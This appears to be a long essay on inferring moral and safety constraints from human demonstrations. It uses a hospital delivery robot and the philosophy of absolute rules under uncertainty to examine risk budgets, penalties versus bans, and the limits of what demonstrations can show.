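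Designers face the same choice when they set a budget. If each breach counts as 1 against the budget, the average count for crossing a room is the chance that a patient is in it. A budget of zero therefore keeps the robot out of any room with even a one-in-a-million chance of a patient. Real sensors can't rule out a patient completely, so the robot might never cross a room. A budget of 0.05 lets it cross when the chance is 5% or less.

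Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) contains a well-known objection to limits of this kind. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and someone with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier. The shooter believes that he ought to kill people who are knowingly murdering others, but that it is absolutely wrong to kill someone who endangers others unknowingly. Suppose each skier has an independent 3% chance of being unaware of the danger. Under a 5% limit, he may shoot either skier on its own terms, but he may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one of them is unaware is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%.

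The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains why he can't escape the problem by judging each shot separately. If he had only one bullet but could hit both skiers with it, he would be considering a single act with a 5.9% risk. It is hard to believe that he is permitted to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

This problem arises with the robot's trips. Suppose two rooms each have a 3% chance of being occupied, and the budget is 0.05 per trip. The robot may cross one room in the morning and the other in the afternoon, but it may not cross both on the same trip, because the average cost would be 0.06. The risk to each patient is the same either way, so whether the robot may cross both rooms depends on how an engineer divided its work into trips.

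One reply is to apply the limit to everything an agent does over time. Huemer tests this idea on criminal trials, because far more people agree that punishing the innocent is wrong than agree about the skiers. Suppose the limit is 5% and courts are very cautious, convicting a defendant only if the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 0.005%. If the chance were just below 0.005% in each of a million convictions, the courts would still punish about 50 innocent people and would be almost certain to punish at least one, so the limit would forbid having courts. If each juror had a separate tally, one who had already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence would have to be 99% sure the next time, while a new juror would need to be only 95% sure. If each robot had its own tally, a hospital could get around the limit by buying another robot.

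*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) replies that constraints protect individual people, so the limit should apply to each person's risk of being wronged. The risk of wronging each skier is only 3%, so the shooter may kill both. Likewise, the robot may cross both rooms on one trip. This fits Nozick's concern with separate persons better than a limit on total risk does. But the original problem returns if both risks fall on the same patient, and Huemer has a more damaging case.

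A soldier can end a just war in two ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent noncombatant, or he can have a computer pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is a 10% risk of killing any one innocent person, he may not shoot the brother but may use the computer, because each resident of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%.

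Some absolutists forbid only intentional harm to the innocent, hoping that people can be certain of their own intentions. Huemer answers that someone can intentionally harm a person who has a 3% chance of being innocent, so these absolutists still need a limit on acceptable risk. He concludes that the straightforward solution is to give every moral reason a finite weight. If a breach that is certain to occur has weight W, a breach with probability p has weight p × W. This removes the need for a limit on risk, but it means that no rule is absolute.

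A penalty already works this way. A penalty of 60 outweighs the 40 points the robot gains from the shortcut if a patient is certainly there, but the robot will still cross whenever the chance of a patient is below two-thirds. Few patients would regard that as respecting the rule. To keep the robot out whenever the chance is above 5%, the designers would need a penalty of 800.

Finite numbers can even represent an absolute rule if there is a ceiling on how much good an act can do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. Killing for certain is then never justified, but a risk of up to 10% can be. Similarly, if no shortcut on the ward can gain the delivery robot more than 40 points, a penalty of 800 ensures that it never knowingly enters an occupied room, though it will still cross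 rooms that are probably empty. A ceiling works less well in moral life, where the stakes have no obvious maximum. Each additional life saved has to count for less as the total approaches the ceiling, and the entry notes that this leads to extreme caution about risk near the ceiling.

Another option is to rank plans by their chance of a breach and consider everything else only to break ties. The robot would then accept any delay to reduce the chance from 3% to 2.9%. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that strict priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. The encyclopedia entry mentions a version that ignores very small probabilities, but somebody then has to choose the threshold.

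All these schemes assume that the cost of an act depends on how it turns out. If the robot speeds through a room with a 50% chance of being occupied and finds it empty, the trip has a cost of zero, the same as if the room had been certain to be empty. A deontologist might disagree, because on one view the entry describes, recklessly endangering someone can violate their rights even if no harm results.

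### When the rule itself is uncertain

The robot can also be unsure about the rule. It may see clearly that a patient is in bed but have watched too few porters to know whether that matters. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this problem. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and the program aims to return a constraint that, with at least that probability, is at least as strict as the true one.

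The program represents permission as a matter of degree. In Subramanian and colleagues' example, some fraction of people would judge a given trip safe. That fraction is unknown, so the program keeps a probability distribution over its possible values, and demonstrations that resemble the trip shift the distribution toward 1. Earlier methods used the distribution's average, which does not guarantee that the constraint is strict enough. The new method uses a low value, chosen so that the true fraction is at least that high with 90% probability.

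As a simplified example, suppose all fractions are equally likely at the start and there is no evidence against the trip. One matching demonstration then gives a value of 0.32, nine give 0.79, and ninety-nine give 0.98, so the constraint starts out strict and loosens as evidence accumulates. (In the actual method, a neural network determines how much each demonstration counts for or against the trip.) Designers can also use this to check whether they have enough demonstrations. If the 90% constraint is so strict that the robot can hardly deliver anything, they record more porters and try again.

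The guarantee covers only the error of forbidding too little, so it does not rule out the false ban that the program infers if the designers omit the wiping from the reward. More records of porters going around will not correct that ban. The user also cannot learn from the demonstrations which confidence level to choose. Someone who cares about side constraints would presumably want a higher level for more serious wrongs, but the porters' routes do not show how serious a wrong is.

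Uncertainty about whether a rule exists also adds up differently from uncertainty about whether a room is occupied. Suppose the robot crosses a thousand rooms, each with an independent 3% chance of being occupied. It will almost certainly disturb someone, and on average it will disturb 30 patients. Now suppose that all thousand rooms are occupied and there is a 3% chance that the rule exists. There is then a 3% chance that the robot has broken a rule, but if it has, it has broken it a thousand times. A limit on the average number of breaches treats the two cases alike, because the average is 30 in both. A 5% limit on the chance of any breach would forbid the trips through rooms that are probably empty and allow the trips through rooms that are all occupied.

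### When every action is forbidden

Making a constraint stricter as a precaution makes it more likely that the robot will have no permitted action. Suppose the robot is crossing an empty room when a nurse wheels the patient back in, and the bed blocks the door. The only other door opens onto an operating theater. The robot has learned never to be in an occupied room and never to be in the theater, so it is not allowed to stay or leave.

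The constraints now rule out every route. In the maximum entropy model, the sum Z is therefore zero, and the formula for a route's probability divides by zero. A planner with a budget of zero has no solution. The robot will still do something, because standing still is also an action. If its designers programmed it to stop whenever planning fails, it will stop in the patient's room, and they will have chosen which rule it breaks, perhaps without realizing it.

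Some programs never report that planning has failed. Liu and colleagues show how to convert a budget into a penalty, and programs that use this conversion typically raise the penalty while the robot exceeds the budget. If no plan can stay within the budget, the penalty keeps rising until it far outweighs the task reward, and the robot then minimizes breaches. In the faulty-map example, a robot trained this way on the state constraint would go through the room to the switch.

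Minimizing breaches may be a reasonable last resort, but a simple hard constraint counts every forbidden step equally. If crossing the theater takes four steps and waiting beside the bed for the nurse to move it takes six, the robot will cross the theater, possibly during an operation. A porter would know that standing beside a bed for a minute is less wrong than crossing the theater.

Deleting options is a poor way to choose among bad ones, as a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson shows. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on uncertainty, a physician named Jill can treat a patient's skin complaint with a drug that will relieve it but not cure it. Of two other drugs, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe the drug that brings partial relief, even though she knows it is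 not the best choice. If she deleted every option she knew to be less than the best, she would have to gamble with his life.

Nozick's theory largely avoids empty option sets. Course notes from Pomona College illustrate this with a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing one. The constraint forbids him to kill but does not require him to prevent others from killing, so he breaks no rule by refusing. If every rule only forbids doing something, a person can keep them all by doing nothing. The robot beside the bed has no permitted option because its constraints apply to states rather than actions. If it had learned not to drive into occupied rooms, it could stay where it was without violating that constraint, since the room was empty when it drove in.

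Doing nothing can still be wrong, however. Someone who has promised to be in two places at noon breaks two promises by staying at home. The AI company Anthropic makes a related point in its constitution for its model Claude, where it tells the model never to see an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

People expect a moral agent in this position to do more than choose from a list. A porter stuck in the room would ask the nurse to pull the bed back, but asking may not be among the robot's possible moves. If that failed, he would choose the lesser wrong and apologize for it, since the rule he broke still applied to him. People might also ask how he got into the situation. The person with two appointments at noon, for example, went wrong when he made the second promise.

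A robot with a learned constraint can avoid such situations fairly well. Qadri and colleagues found that the constraint tends to cover both the breach itself and the positions from which a breach has become unavoidable. A robot that starts outside those positions and predicts events correctly will not enter them. But if it fails to predict the nurse, it is already inside the forbidden region when she arrives. The constraint rules out every position there, so it doesn't help the robot choose which way to move.

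## Whether demonstrations can show that a rule is absolute

The robot learned a hard constraint from the porters, who may or may not treat the rule as absolute themselves. They may think no gain could justify using a sick person's room as a shortcut, or only that saving 40 seconds doesn't justify it. People with either view would take the corridor on every trip, as every porter did.

### The argument from limited stakes

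There is a simple objection to inferring an absolute rule from such records:

1. Demonstrations show what people choose only at the forgone rewards that actually came up.
2. For any finite set of forgone rewards, some finite penalty predicts nearly the same choices as an absolute rule.
3. The absolute rule and that penalty lead to noticeably different choices only when more is at stake.

If these premises are true, no finite set of demonstrations can show that a rule is absolute.

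It is hard to dispute that the records cover only the stakes that came up. It also follows from what a penalty is that higher stakes would bring out the difference, since a porter who minds a breach as much as losing 100 seconds will commit one to save 200. The claim that some finite penalty always fits needs a calculation. In the maximum entropy model, with one point for every ten seconds, the room scores −2 and the corridor −6. A penalty of k points lowers the room's score to −2 − k, so the chance that a porter takes the corridor is

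P(corridor) = 1 / (1 + e^(g − k))

where g is the forgone reward, here 4. An absolute rule makes this probability 1. Over n trips on which the forgone reward never exceeds G, the chance that a porter with the penalty enters the room even once is less than n × e^(G − k), and a large enough k makes that as small as anyone likes. For a thousand trips with a forgone reward of 4, a penalty of 16 points brings it down to 0.6%. A porter who would enter the room to save three minutes could therefore easily go a thousand trips without entering it.

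Demonstrations can still show that a rule has some strength. If the penalty were 2 points, the probability of ten trips in a row by the corridor would be about 6 in 10 billion, so the records almost rule out a penalty that small. They set a minimum for the penalty but no maximum. For the same reason, they can't distinguish an absolute rule from a threshold rule whose threshold is above anything that happened that month, such as a rule with an exception for saving a life.

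The porters' trips all come from the low end of the range of stakes, so they are excellent evidence of what porters will do on similar trips but poor evidence for an absolute rule, which covers the whole range. A defender of constraint learning might reply that every general claim goes beyond its evidence, and that people say copper conducts electricity though nobody has tested every copper wire. But the tested wires are a fair sample of copper wires, and the trips are not a fair sample of the situations an absolute rule covers.

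### What ten trips are worth

With a penalty of 10 points, a porter takes the corridor with probability 0.9975, and ten porters in a row do so with probability 0.976. Under an absolute rule, both probabilities are 1, so the ten trips favor the absolute rule by only 1.025 to 1. Favoring it by 20 to 1 would require about 1,210 trips, or about a month if porters pass occupied rooms 40 times a day. If the alternative were a penalty of 20 points, it would require about 27 million trips, or about 1,800 years at the same rate.

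The table shows how many trips around the room would favor an absolute rule by 20 to 1, for four penalties and three shortcut lengths.

| Penalty | Shortcut saves 40 seconds | Shortcut saves 80 seconds | Shortcut saves 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points (50 seconds) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 points (100 seconds) | 1,210 | 24 | 2 |
| 20 points (200 seconds) | 27 million | 490,000 | 8,900 |
| 40 points (400 seconds) | 13 quadrillion | 240 trillion | 4.3 trillion |

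Once the penalty is well above the stakes, each extra point of penalty multiplies the required number of trips by about 2.7. Raising the stakes is far more informative than adding trips. One porter taking the corridor when the room would have saved 130 seconds is slightly stronger evidence against a penalty of 10 points than 1,210 porters giving up 40 seconds each.

Even these figures depend on an assumption about how often porters make mistakes. A porter with a penalty of 10 points never has a good reason to enter to save 40 seconds, so any entries the model predicts are mistakes. The designers decide how common those mistakes are when they set the reward's scale. At one point a minute, porters make many mistakes, and ten trips would favor an absolute rule over a penalty worth 100 seconds by 23 to 1. At one point a second, reaching the same odds would take about 3 × 10^26 trips. If porters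 never made mistakes, no number of trips would distinguish the rule from the penalty.

The model also assumes that porters with an absolute rule never break it by accident. Real porters might absentmindedly walk into the wrong room. If they did so once in about 400 trips, no number of trips at these stakes would distinguish them from porters with a penalty of 10 points.

### What the formal results prove

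A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example of two explanations that the data can't separate. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 and runs through a certain state, while the second-shortest earns 9 and avoids it. The expert always takes the second. This choice is consistent with the state being off limits, but also with a penalty of 1 + η for passing through it, where η is a small positive number. With the penalty, the shortest path earns 9 − η, slightly less than the other.

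Suppose the program moves to a new environment, where the shortest path still earns 10 but the other path earns only 9 − 2η. The program still avoids the state if it has the constraint, but with the penalty the shortest path scores 9 − η, so the program takes it. On the ward, this could happen if building work slightly slowed travel through the corridor and the robot had learned a penalty that was only just big enough.

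The example proves that two explanations can fit the same demonstrations and imply different actions elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the expert had a constraint. It also doesn't show that penalties in general fail in the new environment, since any penalty above 1 + 2η would have kept the program on the longer path in both environments. Liu and colleagues describe the difference as one of inductive bias, the way a method extends what it has learned to unseen cases.

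Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied programs that already know the constraint and have to infer the reward, the reverse of the porters' problem. One of their preliminary results is that a finite penalty produces exactly the same behavior as the constraint if some policy can keep the constraint with room to spare and the model makes the best policy unique, as the maximum entropy model does. For example, a robot on the ward that may enter occupied rooms on at most 5% of trips acts just like a robot with no limit and a penalty of 6.94 points.

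The match holds only for the task used to calculate the penalty. If the corridor becomes 20 seconds slower, the robot with the limit still enters the room on 5% of trips, but the one with the penalty enters on 28%. In the maximum entropy model, there is also no finite penalty that exactly matches a budget of zero, because a larger penalty makes entering the room less likely but never impossible.

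Their main theorem describes all the rewards that could explain a demonstrator's behavior. When the demonstrator is right at the limit of a constraint, these include rewards that make the restricted option more attractive by any amount. In their example, someone chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2, and a rule allows the better one at most 75% of the time. Without the rule she would choose it 88% of the time, so with the rule she chooses it 75% of the time. She would do the same if it were worth 200. From her choices, an observer who knows about the rule can conclude only that the better action is worth at least 1.1 more than the other, while an observer who doesn't know about it would conclude that the difference is exactly 1.1.

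The theorem takes the constraint as given, so it can't show whether a rule is absolute. It proves that when a rule is binding, people's behavior doesn't show how strongly they were tempted to break it. This makes the ward case harder, because the lowest penalty consistent with the records depends on how much the porters gave up. If their rule is absolute, their trips past occupied rooms will look the same whether they care a little about 40 seconds or a great deal. To measure the temptation, the hospital would again need records from when the rooms are empty.

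Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a learned reward gives the right behavior under every possible limit and in slightly different environments only if it matches the true reward exactly, apart from a constant added everywhere. Demonstrations from one environment are not enough to recover the reward this precisely if any reward at all is a candidate. The designers can solve this problem by suitably narrowing the candidates, but then part of the answer comes from them rather than from the demonstrations.

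### The same lesson as a price or a ban

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, question whether programs need a special method to learn constraints. The usual method has three nested searches. The outermost looks for a cost function, the next looks for a multiplier that sets how many points each unit of cost takes off the reward, and the innermost trains a policy. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the multiplier is unnecessary if the candidate cost functions include every multiple of each candidate, because a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 10 takes off as many points as a cost of 10 with a multiplier of 1. Without the multiplier, the method is ordinary reward learning, in which the program keeps the nominal reward and learns a correction to it.

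In tests on the five simulated robots in the 2022 benchmark, the simpler program, with a few practical adjustments, earned significantly more reward before its first violation than the method of Anwar and colleagues. It also broke the rules less often on most measures. When 20% to 80% of the demonstrations contained violations, it did about as well as that method or better.

Given the same demonstrations, a program designed to find a ban can learn the same function as one designed to find a penalty, which other rewards can outweigh. Hugessen and colleagues say that nothing is lost when the robot moves to a new task, because its designers can treat the learned function as a constraint there and calculate a new multiplier. They are right, but it is then the designers who make the rule strict, since they could equally well keep the old multiplier and treat the function as a penalty.

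*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares learning a reward correction with learning a constraint. Learning a correction takes less data. With a discount factor of 0.95, the upper bound on the number of samples is 400 times higher for a constraint. But a fixed correction can fail in a new environment, for the same reason as in the two-path example. In four grid worlds, the researchers trained programs with a reward of 1 at the goal, then raised it to 2, 7, 7 and 15 respectively and made movement less reliable. The programs that carried over a reward correction entered forbidden squares, while those that carried over a constraint learned to stay out and earned about as much as the expert.

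Yue and colleagues appear to disagree with Hugessen and colleagues because the two papers describe different ways of using what a program has learned. Yue and colleagues kept the correction fixed when the reward rose. Enforcing a constraint means recalculating the multiplier, so that the penalty rises whenever the reward for violating the constraint does.

Neither result is evidence that the demonstrators' rule was absolute. Yue and colleagues assume a hard constraint both in their central guarantee, that a learned constraint keeps the program out of squares forbidden in both environments, and in their theorem on how corrections fail. They acknowledge that the guarantee disappears with a soft constraint, because changes in the environment can then offset a learned cost too, although a cost still withstands changes in the reward better than a correction does.

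The ranking can reverse if the supposition is false. For example, the porters' rule may really be a penalty of 10 points that the robot has learned as a ban. When the robot starts carrying blood, it will then refuse shortcuts that every porter would take. The grid worlds could not reveal this mistake, because the researchers had made the forbidden squares off limits at any reward.

The 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues makes the same assumption, since its problem definition requires the expert to satisfy the constraint with probability 1. It labels every better-scoring imagined trip as forbidden, whether the trip earns one point more or fifty. That label is right if the rule is absolute, but if the rule is a penalty, it is right only for trips whose extra points don't exceed the penalty.

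### Preferring the simpler rule

Scientists often choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and "never enter an occupied room" seems simpler than "never enter an occupied room unless it saves more than 170 seconds." Constraint learning methods already favor simplicity by searching for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations.

But this preference concerns how much the rule forbids. It favors a ban on one room over a ban on the whole ward, and it applies after the designers have decided that no amount of reward can outweigh a violation. In one of the methods in the 2022 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, that decision appears in a single term of the formula. The program scores each step between 0 for violating and 1 for permitted and adds the logarithm of the score to the reward. A score of 0 therefore subtracts infinitely many points, but a score close to 0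 subtracts a finite number, such as 6.9 points for a score of 0.001.

Designers could extend the preference to strictness by favoring the absolute rule from the start. For example, they could assign a 50% probability to the rule being absolute and spread the other 50% evenly over penalties from 0 to 100 points. After a thousand trips by the corridor, each with a forgone reward of 4, the probability that the rule is absolute would rise to 53%. A million trips would raise it to 55%. If the penalties ranged up to 1,000 points, a thousand trips would raise it to only 50.3%. Nearly all the confidence comes from the 50% that the designers assigned at the start.

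That head start would need its own justification. Physicists can point to a long record of simple laws that held well beyond the first experiments. Human rules have no such record, and people often bend the ones they call absolute. On the ward, the case of the bleeding patient suggests that the simpler hypothesis is false.

### One constraint across many tasks

A rule that porters follow on many kinds of delivery looks more serious than one they are seen following only when they carry linen. The paper *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of finding a constraint that several tasks share, such as a self-driving car having to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. The paper prefers recovering a hard constraint to learning a "softened" penalty, arguing that an explicit unsafe region is more useful when safety is critical. This is a sensible engineering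 reason, but it would be just as sensible if the demonstrators had been weighing the rule against other considerations.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, tested the idea in a simulated maze. A four-legged robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one incurred a penalty. An expert program that knew the true penalties demonstrated ten tasks with different goals. From one task, the learner inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining them did not work either. When the learner used all ten tasks to find a single constraint, it approximately recovered the real walls.

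If the robot on the ward sees only linen trips, it might conclude that the kitchen is forbidden, because porters carrying linen never go there. Seeing meal deliveries would correct that. Varied demonstrations like these help the robot learn where the rule applies, which is a separate question from how strict the rule is.

Kim and colleagues also prove when the true constraint can be recovered exactly, except for its scale. The proof requires as many different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, so a ward divided into 200 squares with five possible moves would need 1,000. No policy may be a mixture of the others, and each must be the best for its task. In each task, the constraint must also stop the expert from getting more reward, because otherwise the expert would behave the same way without it. Even then, the program learns only how bad one breach is compared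 with another, because the demonstrations would be the same if every breach were a million times worse.

When the limit on total cost is zero, the scale of the cost doesn't affect what the robot does, so the method doesn't have to estimate it. If a new task makes breaking the rule ten times as tempting, the program raises the multiplier to match. The rule therefore holds against new temptations because of the method, regardless of what the experts would have done.

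Kim and colleagues think exact recovery is too strict a goal, because the learned constraint needs to be right only where a robot's tasks would reward it for going. Their weaker guarantee is that if the program learns from enough tasks from some source, its policies will be about as safe and as successful as the expert's, on average, over new tasks from the same source. This may be enough for a hospital's linen deliveries. But if one delivery in ten thousand is an emergency, a robot could get every emergency wrong and still meet the guarantee.

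*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement to know what each demonstrator wanted. Its program builds a safe set from the demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues describe it as treating any unseen behavior as unsafe. A robot trained this way would stay out of occupied rooms in an emergency because it had never seen a porter go in. As with the method of Papadopoulos and Vouros, the robot would be avoiding the unfamiliar, so its behavior would not be evidence of an absolute rule.

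In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) turn a learned constraint into a filter that changes a robot's commands as little as possible to keep it safe. They point out that the proof by Qadri and colleagues also covers learning from many tasks. Even so, an ideal program would recover only which states are unsafe, not how strong the constraint against entering them is. Yang and Sibai's own program gives each state a score, and the researchers choose the cutoff above which a state counts as unsafe. They used 0.6 for two of their four simulated systems, 0.4 for the third and 0.3 for the fourth.

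Different tasks can still provide evidence about how strict the rule is if they raise the stakes. Suppose porters also carry laboratory samples that spoil quickly, so that each second of delay matters three times as much and taking the corridor forgoes 12 points of reward. Two such trips by the corridor would favor an absolute rule over a penalty of 10 points by 70 to 1, but ten such trips would favor it over a penalty of 20 points by only 1.003 to 1. The sample trips raise the lower limit that the records place on the penalty, but the records still place no upper limit on it.

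### Raising the stakes on purpose

Waiting for high-stakes situations is slow, so an experimenter might create them. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) work out what a program could learn if it chose the tasks. They divide a person's reward into a part that changes with the task, which the program is given, and a part that stays the same, which it has to infer. The fixed part covers concerns such as health, money and "not violating moral and legal principles."

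The program does this by setting the task reward for staying in each situation and observing whether the person stays or leaves. She stays if the reward outweighs whatever she dislikes about the situation and leaves if it doesn't, so each choice halves the range of possible penalties. If the hospital knew that a porter's penalty for entering an occupied room was between 0 and 64 points, it could determine the penalty to within one point from six well-chosen deliveries.

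This is much better than 27 million linen trips. But the proof assumes that the fixed part of the reward is never larger than 1 in size, on whatever scale the designers use. An absolute rule would need a penalty larger than any number, so the method excludes it before the first test. If a porter followed an absolute rule, the program would report a penalty close to the top of its range.

The hospital could drop the upper limit and keep doubling the offer. Starting from a shortcut worth 4 points, the tenth doubling would reach 4,096 points, or more than 11 hours of saved time. The porter will eventually accept if her penalty is finite, which would show that her rule is not absolute. If her rule is absolute, she will refuse every offer, but the hospital will never be able to conclude from any number of refusals that it is absolute.

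Amin and colleagues also consider a case where the program doesn't choose the tasks. The program proposes what to do in each one, and the person corrects it when the proposal is noticeably worse than what she would have done. The program may never learn her full reward, but it can limit the number of corrections. That limit depends on the same assumption about size.

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to select the scenarios in which a human demonstration would reveal the most about an unknown reward. In most earlier methods, a person showed what they would do in a single state, while in this one they can demonstrate a longer sequence of actions. This should reduce the number of demonstrations a program needs. The result is still a reward function, though, and an absolute rule could appear in it only as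 an infinite penalty.

Raising the stakes also has a practical limit. A hospital can ask a porter to hurry, but it can't arrange for a patient to bleed to death at the far end of the ward. It could simulate the emergency, but the porter would know that nobody was dying. It could also ask her what she would do, but that would no longer be learning from behavior.

A delivery robot may not need an absolute rule. If no delivery could gain more than 40 points by entering an occupied room, a few tests with slightly larger gains would show how the porters would act whenever they knew a patient was there.

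A ban and a large penalty can still lead to different choices when the porters aren't sure whether a room is occupied, which suggests a way to test large penalties without an emergency. Suppose a room has a 1% chance of being occupied and crossing it saves 40 seconds. A porter who weighs the penalty against the time saved would treat a 100-point penalty as only 1 point, so she would usually go through. If she takes the corridor anyway, that one detour favors a rule against any risk of crossing an occupied room over a 100-point penalty by 21 to 1. If the patient were certainly there, the hospital would learn almost nothing about a penalty that large from the same detour.

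The objection still holds, because a penalty of 1,000 points would also explain the detour. The penalty now has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of a breach, and that ratio has a highest value in any set of real trips, so a large enough finite penalty would explain every detour in the set. The opposite result would be no easier to interpret, because a porter who walks through the room might have either a penalty below 400 points or an absolute rule that applies only when she believes someone is inside.

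## What an observed violation says about a rule

As long as no porter enters an occupied room, any sufficiently large penalty would explain the detours. A single breach seems to put an upper limit on the penalty. Suppose that porters took the corridor on 999 trips past occupied rooms, and that on one other trip a porter walked through an occupied room.

At least three explanations are possible. The rule may have had an exception. Perhaps it only forbade entering uninvited, and the patient saw the porter at the door and waved him through. The stakes may have reached the rule's threshold, for example if he was carrying blood to a woman who was bleeding to death at the far end of the ward. Or he may have done wrong because he wanted to get to lunch sooner.

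The robot should learn something different in each case. If there was an exception, it may enter whenever a patient waves it in, even to save two seconds. If the stakes reached a threshold, it may enter in a comparable emergency, whether or not the patient agrees. If the porter did wrong, the robot should keep following the rule, which has not changed. But the recorded route is the same in all three cases, a 50-second trip through the room.

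### One breach in a thousand trips

A program that learns hard constraints the way Scobee and Sastry's does has to drop the ban on occupied rooms after one breach, despite the 999 detours. It could still adopt a narrower ban if its list of candidates includes one. If the list includes "occupied and uninvited," the program can forbid that without classing the porter whom the patient waved in as a rule-breaker. If it includes "occupied, and no emergency," the program can allow the trip with the blood. But "occupied, and not nearly lunchtime" would fit the hungry porter's trip just as well, and the program would then allow porters into occupied rooms shortly before one o'clock. A method that judges a rule only by how well it predicts behavior can't distinguish a genuine exception from a regular kind of misconduct.

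A program that learns a penalty keeps the rule and uses the breach to work out its price. In the maximum entropy model, the odds of a porter taking the corridor rather than the room are e^(k − g), where k is the penalty and g is the forgone reward, here 4 points. The observed odds were 999 to 1, so the best-fitting penalty is

k = 4 + ln 999 = 4 + 6.9 = 10.9

At ten seconds a point, the penalty equals 109 seconds. A robot that subtracts this penalty and picks the better option will stay out of the room if going in would save 40 seconds, but will go in to save two minutes. If the porter's one violation was actually due to hunger, the robot will disturb patients to save two minutes because of what it learned from that violation.

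The inferred penalty depends on how often porters lapse, which may have little to do with how serious they think a lapse is. One breach in a hundred trips would give a penalty of 8.6 points and one in ten thousand would give 13.2, so each tenfold drop in the rate adds only about 2.3 points, or 23 seconds. A single breach also gives an imprecise estimate of the rate, so the 95% confidence interval for the penalty runs from 9.2 to 14.6 points.

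The penalty of 10.9 points comes from pooling the porters' trips and may not apply to any one porter. Suppose fifty porters made twenty trips each, and only one of them entered, once. The same calculation gives that porter a penalty of 6.9 points. The other forty-nine never entered, and any of them might hold an absolute rule.

Penalty learning does better with a threshold, provided the designers include the stakes in the reward. Suppose each second counts ten times as much when a porter is carrying blood to an emergency, so the shortcut was worth 40 points on that trip. Any penalty between about 14 and 37 points then fits all thousand trips almost perfectly, and the robot will take the shortcut for emergency blood but not for linen. If the designers leave the urgency out of the reward, the learned penalty is again 10.9 points.

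Neither kind of program can record that the porter acted wrongly. The maximum entropy model treats choosing the worse option as a random slip, but the porter on his way to lunch did what he wanted. To find fault with him, a program would need a standard for judging the demonstrations, but it gets its standard from those same demonstrations. A supervisor could delete his trip, which would leave 999 clean trips and again no upper limit on the penalty, but then the supervisor would be making the moral judgment. The other porters' criticism of him might also mark the trip as wrong (the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought such criticism was part of having a rule), but the records contain only routes.

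### Penalties learned from imperfect compliance

This calculation is a small example of a published method. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) note that people break traffic rules in emergencies. They ask how a program could learn constraints from people who sometimes violate them. Their method learns the reward function that best explains the demonstrations, then subtracts it from the nominal reward to get the penalty at each step.

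To find the penalties, the program raises them wherever its current model predicts more visits than the demonstrators made and lowers them wherever it predicts fewer. On the ward, it would start with no penalty and predict that 982 of every 1,000 trips go through the room. It would then raise the penalty until it predicted 1 in 1,000, which happens at 10.9 points.

In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022), Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues tested the method on the kind of 9-by-9 grid that Scobee and Sastry had used. The traveler lost 4 points for each straight move, gained 10 for reaching the goal, and lost 50 for entering a forbidden square or a square of a forbidden color. One move in ten failed and sent the traveler in a random direction. From ten sets of 100 demonstrations, the program almost never inferred a penalty where there was none.

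Scobee and Sastry's method learns only hard constraints, so to compare their own method with it, the researchers had to decide how large a penalty must be to count as a ban. They converted each penalty into a probability that the step is forbidden and set the cutoff at 0.6, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.4 times the typical spread of rewards on the grid. A "hard" constraint here is therefore only a penalty that is large relative to that spread. With this cutoff, the method did about as well as Scobee and Sastry's.

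The penalties also transferred. In 50 trials, the program learned from 50 demonstrations on one grid and then from 50 on another with a different layout. It learned faster and earned more on the second grid than a program that started there from scratch.

These tests included hardly any deliberate breaches. The penalty for a violation was 50 points, as much as for twelve extra moves, so the demonstrator, a program following the best policy for the grid, would seldom have had reason to commit one. Most violations in its records were presumably failed moves. Handling failed moves is useful, since real porters sometimes walk into the wrong room, but these accidents differ from violations committed in an emergency or as wrongdoing.

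Like the earlier methods, this one misses rules that nobody is tempted to break. In a 2021 workshop version, Glazier and colleagues reported that it underestimated real constraints roughly 8% to 10% of the time, however many demonstrations it had. The 2022 paper omits this measure as misleading, because demonstrations can't reveal such rules.

The 2021 paper adds a model of how people weigh a rule against a task. It uses multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological account in which a person deliberates by attending to one consideration at a time. The two considerations here are how good each move is for the task alone and how good it is once the penalties are included. At each step, the model picks one consideration at random, compares the moves by it, and adds the result to a running preference for each move. When time runs out, it chooses the move with the highest preference.

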